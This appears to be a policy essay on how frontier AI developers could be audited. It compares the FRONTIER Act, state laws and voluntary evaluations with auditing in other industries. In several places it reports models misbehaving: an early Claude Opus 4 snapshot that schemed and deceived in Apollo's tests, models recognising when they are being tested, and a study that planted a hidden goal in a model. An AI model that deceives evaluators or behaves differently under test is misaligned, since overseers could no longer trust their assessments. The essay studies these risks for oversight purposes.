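The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier.

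The bill would probably still apply to Anthropic, at least in part. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has at least one. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, and it applies the safety framework, release reports and emergency orders only to them. If Anthropic's count uses the same method as the bill, an IVO could therefore be working inside Anthropic with no mandate to assess one of its best models. A company that reached the same abilities without ever crossing the threshold would have no obligations under the bill.

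The Under Secretary could not fix this, because the bill allows officials only to raise the 10²⁶ figure. The bill also requires them to set the figure so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms. These two requirements conflict. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about an eighth of that in 2029, and the figure would have to fall to keep covering it.

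King supports the bill but wants officials to be able to raise or lower the figure. He would prefer to add a second trigger that covers any model scoring high enough on demanding benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. Benchmark scores would track danger more closely than computing power does, but somebody would have to run the benchmarks on every plausible model, and a developer would gain by scoring low.

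King also objects to the requirement that a developer exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it sold anything and still not count as "very large". With less than $50 million in revenue, it would not even count as "large", so it would not need a compliance audit either. King would apply the duty to developers that exceed either threshold.

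### Progress in Congress and the states

The FRONTIER Act is not law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said that month the bill would no longer advance, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also reports that Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline. It would put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge and allow corrective orders when a developer fails to address serious risks, which would fill the gap in the July text. No version had reached a floor vote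 by 27 November. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Faisal expects Democrats, who will control both chambers, to be more receptive.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, federal compliance audits would start at about the same time, and the act might block the Illinois audits. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits. It does not define "new", so a court might have to decide whether an Illinois duty enacted in 2026 but first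 due in 2028 is new.

California considered a different arrangement in SB 813. A private organisation accredited by the state attorney general would have set safety standards, and developers that met them would have gained protection from some lawsuits. Participation would have been voluntary. AI Frontiers reports that the bill, which the non-profit Fathom backed, failed in the 2026 session. A certificate that protects a company in court is worth a lot of money, so the company has a strong reason to seek whoever will grant one most easily.

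Connecticut has enacted a weaker form of the same bargain. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model.

California's existing frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require audits. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It concludes that California will need a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning more people able to do the checking. The audit laws face the same shortage, because requiring developers to hire expert auditors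 does not increase the number of experts available.

### What METR and Apollo have been able to do

Until such laws take effect, the best evidence on private auditing of frontier models comes from voluntary work, much of it by METR and Apollo Research. Neither has completely audited a company.

METR's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) describes some of the best access METR had in that period. METR had the model for four weeks before release, could read its reasoning and received written answers from OpenAI about its training. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR could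 not fully check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

Apollo has shown that a private assessor can give a developer unwelcome advice. In 2025 it tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release, and said it had largely fixed the problem before launch. This is a good result for voluntary testing, though Anthropic itself decided whether the fix was good enough.

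In 2026 Apollo took the rarer step of declining to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had only a few days with an early version, whose outputs repeatedly mentioned that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour but declined because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model anyway. Under a licensing law, a regulator would at least have to be told of such a refusal.

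Outside auditors have had little time after incidents as well as before releases. Those who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, reportedly had only six days. An investigation can be faster than an evaluation because it does not always require new tests. But outsiders may need several days to learn which logs exist and which employees to ask, and they depend on the company for both.

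This record probably makes private assessment look somewhat better than it is, because the public learns only about the work that developers allow assessors to describe. Still, it shows that a private body can find and report serious problems without legal powers. METR and Apollo were limited mostly by time and access, and the FRONTIER Act would help with both for the models it covers.

### The auditor's customer

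METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. It therefore avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends on developers to invite it back. A commercial IVO would depend on them for both invitations and fees.

AI Frontiers considers this the main design flaw in the IVO proposals. An IVO that developers select and pay can lose money by holding them to a high standard. King expects competition to push the other way, because auditors would build reputations and no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But speed and low prices serve the developer, and the public may be better off with a slow auditor that asks for one more month of testing. The public's protection comes from King's other safeguard, the threat of losing a licence.

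How well that threat works depends on how likely the IVO is to get caught. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and expects a 50% chance of losing that client if it writes a damning report. Its expected loss from honesty is $10 million. Suppose also that its licence is worth $100 million and that officials would discover a softened report 5% of the time. Its expected loss from softening the report is then $5 million, so it loses more by being honest. If officials caught 15% of softened reports, that expected loss would rise to $15 million, and honesty would be the better financial choice. A rule that stopped developers from changing IVOs for several years would have a similar effect, because an IVO would be less likely to lose its client over an honest report.

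These figures are invented, and many auditors would report honestly even at some loss to themselves, but the pressure is real. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India found that changing who assigned and paid them made their reports more accurate. A pooled fund could similarly keep an AI auditor's fee from depending on the client's approval.

An auditor learns a great deal from talking to a developer's employees, whose jobs the developer also controls. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers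 in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

Korbak and OpenAI disagree about METR's part in the firings. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid. Outsiders who have not seen the messages cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a genuine breach or used its rules to discourage candour.

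The effect on other employees may not depend on which account is right. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who are unsure what could get them dismissed can protect themselves by telling an auditor less, which would make interviews much less useful. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to a developer's personnel, but it has no provision protecting them from dismissal for what they tell an auditor.

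### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the next two levels, they need progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

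The levels would make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. When a developer announces that an outside body tested its model, few readers know whether the test took four days or four months. If the level were published, customers could see how thorough the audit was, and insurers could set their premiums accordingly. A regulator could also set a minimum level, which would stop developers from choosing a less searching audit to save money or avoid trouble. METR's four weeks of testing GPT-5 and Apollo's few days of testing Opus 4.6 would rank near the bottom of the scale, however skilled the testers were.

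A high level would not make the auditor independent. Two firms could have the same access for the same number of months, and the one more worried about losing its client could still write a more favorable report. If the auditor decides which level its own audit has reached, the developer can bargain over that too. The levels are therefore most useful when a regulator assigns or at least checks them, and uses them alongside rules on payment and dismissal.

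The few existing reviews that Brundage and colleagues counted reached only AAL-1, so the upper levels are also a long way off. If a law demanded AAL-4 today, auditors who did not know how to do the work would probably issue reports labelled AAL-4 anyway.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's risks before setting a premium and would lose money if it underestimated them. By contrast, under the FRONTIER Act's immunity clause, an IVO could approve a model that later caused a disaster and owe the victims nothing.

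The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, so insurers would be tempted to win customers by being undemanding. But an insurer that did this would be selling cover below its cost, whereas an auditor can keep the fee whatever happens later. The insurer could also insist on particular safeguards or charge more until the developer adopts them, which would give the developer some reason to act on the insurer's findings without an order from a regulator.

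Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but few exist for severe accidents involving frontier AI. Insurers would have to rely on evaluations and expert judgement, perhaps by hiring the same small group of specialists that IVOs would need. Overestimating the risk might make cover unaffordable, while insurers who underestimated it might not find out for a long time, because the hypothetical example of auditors with clean records applies equally to insurers.

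The incentive also stops at the policy's limit. An insurer that covers $5 billion of damage loses the same amount from a $5 billion accident as from a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $95 billion of damage. A legislature could require more cover, but private insurers might not have enough capital to provide it, especially if one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. And an insurer pays only when a court would hold its client liable. A victim might be unable to prove which model was used in an attack, or that the developer was at fault, and the insurer would then owe nothing.

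Mandatory insurance therefore seems best suited to serious harms that an insurer could still pay for, such as a model damaging a customer's computer systems. For the largest catastrophes, the insurer has too little of its own money at stake, and the government would need another way to check whether anyone had looked hard enough for the risks.

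## What other industries show about public and private auditors

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from an experiment in Indian factories. Other industries have no comparable experiments, but they have decades of experience with private auditors, government inspectors and mixtures of the two.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper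 audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in 2009 and 2010, working with the regulator. They studied all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

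- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

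Toward the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59% of them above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

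The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the cut at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was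 less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the average cut is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses. Duflo and colleagues make the sensible economic argument that the changes depend on one another, though the trial did not test this. For example, an auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could take the extra money and carry on as before.

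The trial also didn't compare private auditors with public employees, since all the auditors were private. In a companion trial of the state's own inspectors, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect that the random visits were badly targeted, because they caught fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. They estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. A government AI auditor with a small staff might similarly do better by concentrating on the most worrying developers and models than by giving every model the same tests.

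Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Each plant now pays for its own audit, but software picks the auditor and the price is fixed, so the plant has no say in either. However, Duflo and colleagues warned that over a longer period, the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

### Nine industries compared

The Gujarat trial shows how to make private audits more honest. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, ask when a government should do the auditing itself. They started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, narrowed these to sectors that file many patents, and chose a typical product or security system in each. This gave them nine cases:

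- civil aircraft
- medical software
- company accounts
- credit ratings of securities
- radio devices
- large online platforms
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants
- cybersecurity at defence contractors
- cybersecurity in the power grid

The online-platform case is European and the other eight are American.

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies generally do more of the auditing in industries that are more "critical" and have fewer large firms. They use this finding to derive a three-step method for deciding who should do a particular audit.

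1. **Criticality.** How badly could outsiders be hurt, how uncertain is the risk, how costly is it to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive is the information? If the answers are worrying, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard.
2. **Efficiency.** Who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most cheaply? A large volume of routine audits favours private firms, because a public body would struggle to do them all.
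3. **Suitable auditors.** Which kind of auditor best fits the needs identified in the first two steps?

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks, especially in tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and simpler black-box tests such as standard benchmarks. This division reflects differences between the test methods. Repeating a benchmark takes few resources and reveals little, while a deep search for weapons-related abilities takes many resources and could produce instructions for an attacker.

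Stein and colleagues' argument from other industries is fairly loose. They score each industry with rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results as a measure of public concern and auditors' market salaries as a measure of specialised skill. More importantly, they describe who audits each industry but don't measure whether the audits work. They assume that an arrangement will be effective if it suits the industry's conditions. But lobbying, scandal and habit also shape who audits an industry, so a common arrangement may not be a good one.

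They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They counted the relevant government staff in other industries, divided by each industry's revenue, and multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. The aviation ratio gives 600–900 people, and the medical device ratio gives 100–200. The nuclear cybersecurity ratio gives 1,250–2,000, but it is greatly inflated because they divided by the small market for nuclear cybersecurity products instead of the revenue of nuclear plants. The ratio for company accounts is far too low because they counted two employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and left out the staff of the separate body that inspects auditors.

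Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of auditing needed, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If AI revenue quadrupled to $100 billion, applying aviation's ratio would give about 2,900 auditors, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. Their survey of 11 people with auditing expertise is a better starting point. Respondents estimated that having experts probe one model for dangerous abilities would in future take 10 to 100 people working for a month. Several such investigations for each of a dozen major models a year could occupy anywhere from perhaps a few dozen people to a few hundred.

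In 2024, Stein and colleagues treated the severity of AI's risks as an open question. UK AISI has since watched models complete its hardest simulated cyberattacks, so the case for counting hacking tests as critical is now much stronger. Hacking tests also show that access levels are a poor way to divide the work. An auditor can run one with black-box access, yet the results may be highly sensitive, and the July 2026 incident showed that the test itself can endanger outsiders. Under the first step of the paper's method, a public body or an auditor it appoints should run such tests. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes internal access useful for many more questions than it was in 2024.

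The staffing gap remains large. CAISSI's regular budget of $10 million would cover only 50 people at $200,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for running the models.

### Who checks, who chooses and who pays

The industries below have used quite different arrangements. Industry often pays for the audits, but companies cannot always choose who checks their work.

| Industry | Who checks? | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who can act? |
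|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories since 2015 | Private auditors | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price | State regulator |
| US aircraft design | Government staff and the manufacturer's employees | Government for its staff; mainly the manufacturer for its own | Government and manufacturer | Federal Aviation Administration |
| US company accounts | Private accounting firms, which a separate body inspects | The company | The company | SEC; the inspecting body can also penalise auditors |
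| US offshore drilling before 2010 | Government inspectors | Government | Mostly the government | Minerals Management Service |
| US nuclear plants | Government inspectors | Government | Mostly plant operators, through compulsory fees | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues compare nine cases and rank aviation second for public involvement in auditing. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the work of approving new aircraft to the manufacturers' employees. These employees act for the FAA, while the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers.

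Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor showed it pointing too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline crews would need.

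Pressure on the Boeing employees who did work for the FAA was part of the problem. A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the respondents who did this work had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's own knowledge was just as important. An agency can safely delegate a routine check if it understands the aircraft well enough to recognise when the check is no longer routine. FAA staff who knew only the early, weaker version of MCAS could not recognise this. An AI auditor who has tested only an early snapshot of a model has the same problem.

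The MAX is weaker evidence against the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act, because an IVO would be a separate organisation whose staff the developer could not fire. Aviation's long record of delegation also includes many safe aircraft and decades of falling accident rates. The FAA has since reduced Boeing's delegated powers but not abolished them. It took over the final safety sign-off of each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of that work.

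### Company accounts and the inspectors of auditors

Public companies in the United States choose and pay the accounting firms that audit them. Until 2002 the profession largely policed itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. Enron's collapse in 2001 discredited this system. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. The firm had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

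Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea.

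Each year the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), this rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The next two firms did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton.

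Accounts can be correct even when the audit was deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky, so its deficiency rates probably overstate how common problems are across all audits. But investors rely on an audit opinion because it is supposed to rest on evidence, so they would want to know if the auditor lacked that evidence, even if the accounts turned out to be right.

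The sudden improvement in 2025 could mean better audits or gentler inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) favors the second explanation. It puts the odds of the overall drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14–17%. The SEC under the second Trump administration had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings privately before publication, so the public would not know if the new board had removed any findings.

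Other figures are evidence against a general collapse in standards. Inspectors still found faults in a third of the audits they checked at BDO and Grant Thornton. They also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from over 75% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). If the PCAOB became lenient, it did so mainly toward the biggest firms, which also have the most money to spend on improving. An October staff report found better audits across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026), but it does little to settle doubts about the PCAOB because the PCAOB produced it.

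Evidence from abroad adds to those doubts. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in an international survey of audit regulators, the share of inspected company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. If the Big Four had found a much better way to audit, their sister firms in other countries would have reason to copy it, though this could take time.

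There are no comparable inspection figures from before 2002, so nobody can use these rates to show how much the PCAOB improved auditing. But because the PCAOB published results under a consistent measure, outsiders had several years of figures for each firm and noticed the odd pattern in 2025. If an AI regulator inspected IVOs in secret, outsiders would find a similar change in its standards much harder to spot.

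### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

The US government's own inspectors did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. The rig's safety regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. An MMS inspector had visited the rig on 1 April and issued no citations.

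The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling at the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, had conflicting duties. It leased seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them, which brought the government billions of dollars a year, while also regulating their safety. The president's commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate. MMS also had too few inspectors, roughly 60 for more than 3,000 installations in the Gulf of Mexico, and the commission found that its staff often lacked the training and engineering experience to judge deepwater drilling.

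Some inspectors had also grown too close to the industry. A 2010 report by the Interior Department's inspector general described staff at a Louisiana office accepting hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. The government paid these staff, but the prospect of a job at an oil company could influence them as much as a salary from one.

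It is hard to say how much each weakness contributed. Most of the misconduct in Louisiana took place years before the explosion, and an honest inspector with too little training could also have missed the danger. The government responded mainly by splitting MMS into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. CAISI's position is only partly similar. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, but it does not collect royalties on the models it tests.

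### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed its own inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each site. They work there full time and can enter without notice, and plant staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC normally moves inspectors within seven years to keep them from becoming too attached to one plant. Plant operators fund most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors or withhold the money after a bad report.

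Unlike visiting auditors, resident inspectors see a plant on ordinary days. They can attend the morning meeting, notice that a repair keeps being postponed and ask the engineer why. AI auditors who now get a few days with a model before its release have no comparable view of the developer's daily work.

Even so, the NRC missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors had seen signs of the leak for years without recognising how serious it was. In late 2001 the NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to limit the owner's costs.

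The NRC's managers decided to delay, and more inspectors on site might not have changed that decision. A regulator with full access and the power to close a plant can still hesitate to use that power when doing so would cost a company a lot of money. A Commerce Secretary deciding whether to suspend the country's most profitable AI model would face the same pressure.

### What carries over to AI

Random assignment is less useful in AI because there are far fewer companies to audit than there are factories in Gujarat. The Gujarat trial had dozens of audit firms, whereas choosing at random between two or three IVOs would change little, especially if one of them already worked for the developer as a consultant. But a regulator could assign the auditor and set the fee without a lottery, and could make the assignment last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor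 needs time to learn a client's business, as it certainly would with a frontier developer.

Having few developers also makes resident inspectors affordable. Placing four at each of six companies would take 24 people. Specialists would still be needed to test models, but the inspectors could follow release decisions, read incident logs and tell the specialists when a model had changed. The hard part would be finding inspectors who understand frontier AI well enough to interpret what they see. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant also had access to the evidence, but they misread it.

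The speed of change in AI is a bigger obstacle. A nuclear inspector can spend seven years learning a plant whose basic design stays the same, and an airliner may fly for decades after certification, but AI developers replace their leading models within months. In August 2026, the PCAOB published its reports on its 2025 inspections of the largest audit firms. That delay is tolerable in accounting because the firms will do similar audits the next year. An equally slow report on an AI model might describe a product that hardly anyone still used. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by examining things that change more slowly, such as a developer's security and its process for approving releases.

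Back-checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, and also the easiest to misunderstand. A government laboratory could repeat a random fifth of a private auditor's tests on the same version of a model, which would catch an auditor who invented results or did sloppy work. But Gujarat already had agreed methods for measuring pollutants and legal limits on them. AI auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its users, and no agreed level of acceptable risk. The laboratory could repeat a flawed test and get the same wrong answer as the auditor.

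Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. The researchers dealt with this partly by making the back-checks unannounced. AI auditors face a harder version of the problem, because a model may recognise a test without any warning. The closest equivalent to an unannounced back-check would be to check a random sample of records from ordinary use, while protecting users' privacy.

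## The case for auditors employed by the state, and the replies

Government inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and private auditors in Gujarat reported clean air at plants that were polluting. Since state employment does not guarantee a good audit, anyone who wants public employees to audit frontier developers has to show a particular advantage in AI. Supporters claim several, but most depend less on who employs the auditor than on who chooses the auditor and what the law allows.

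### Income from the developer

An auditor who can lose a client has a reason to soften bad news about that client. Public employees earn the same salary whatever they write about a developer. If both claims are true, public auditors should report bad news more freely than auditors whom developers choose and pay.

The Gujarat trial supports the first premise but also suggests a reply, because private auditors there became far more honest under a system in which plants no longer chose or paid them. A government could copy this by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to let developers pick their auditors, but a much weaker reason to put auditors on the public payroll.

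Public employees can also come to depend on developers through their careers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written by Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan argues that a credible government evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Some will want to go back, and a tester who hopes to rejoin a developer may go easy on it. Khan therefore wants rules on recusal and on waiting periods before staff move between the government and developers, neither of which OpenAI's proposal specifies.

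### Secret knowledge

An auditor may need secret information about weapons to judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. The government holds this information and decides who may see it, so government staff seem the natural people to run the tests. OpenAI's own proposal lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate. Khan points out that this is a reason for the government to do the evaluating. OpenAI instead suggests that the government develop its methods with industry.

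However, CAISI's testers cannot use a secret just because another agency knows it. Khan writes that the necessary clearances and channels for sharing data do not yet exist in usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Khan may be too pessimistic, since CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing and specialists from other agencies may join its work. But permission to run classified tests does not give CAISI access to other agencies' files.

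Private organisations can get clearances too. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An audit firm could presumably get one, though developers might release several generations of models while it waited. The argument from secrecy is therefore a good one for tests of weapons and some cyber capabilities. It has little bearing on the rest of an audit, because auditors do not need secret knowledge of weapons to judge whether a developer's safety committee has real power.

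### Legal power

Auditors find more when they have more access, and developers have reasons to limit it. The state can compel developers to grant access, which seems to imply that auditors should work for the state.

Good evidence supports the first premise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. A developer that did not want to share its weights and data could limit a voluntary auditor to querying the model.

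But a law can give the same access to a private auditor, as the FRONTIER Act would. Without such a law, a public auditor such as CAISI or UK AISI has no more power to demand access to a model than a private one.

An auditor also needs someone to act on its findings. OpenAI's proposal would eventually require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would not let it block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

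A power like that probably does belong with a public official, who must answer to courts and legislators for using it. But the official need not be the auditor, and under the FRONTIER Act would not be.

### Keeping what auditors learn

Auditors learn a lot that never reaches their reports, such as which explanations a developer could not defend when questioned. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors who work with several developers can also compare them and spread good practice among them. If the auditors are public employees rather than a contractor's staff, the government can draw on this experience when it writes a law or responds to an emergency.

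The policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues for private evaluators in his September 2026 essay *Send Them In*, doubts that an agency's knowledge would stay useful for long. Several parts of the US government want control of AI policy, and nobody knows which will get it. If one agency builds a team of experts and another gets control, those experts lose their influence, and their agency may be reluctant to transfer them.

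An agency also loses expertise when its staff resign, and a detailed understanding of one model becomes less useful when the developer replaces that model. A government could require private auditors to hand over their test results and working papers, which would preserve some of what they learned but not their judgement. State employment has an advantage in retaining expertise only if the agency keeps both its staff and its authority.

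### Judging the private auditors

A government that licenses private auditors has to judge them by their methods, because catastrophes are too rare for track records to be much use. Only people who understand frontier testing can do that, so the government needs such people even if it never audits a developer itself.

Khan's criticism of OpenAI's proposal strengthens this argument. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop ways of measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. CAISI would officially write the methods, but it would work on them with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supplied. Whoever writes such a test largely decides what counts as dangerous. If government staff could not challenge the companies' suggestions, the companies would in effect set the standard and the government would only endorse it.

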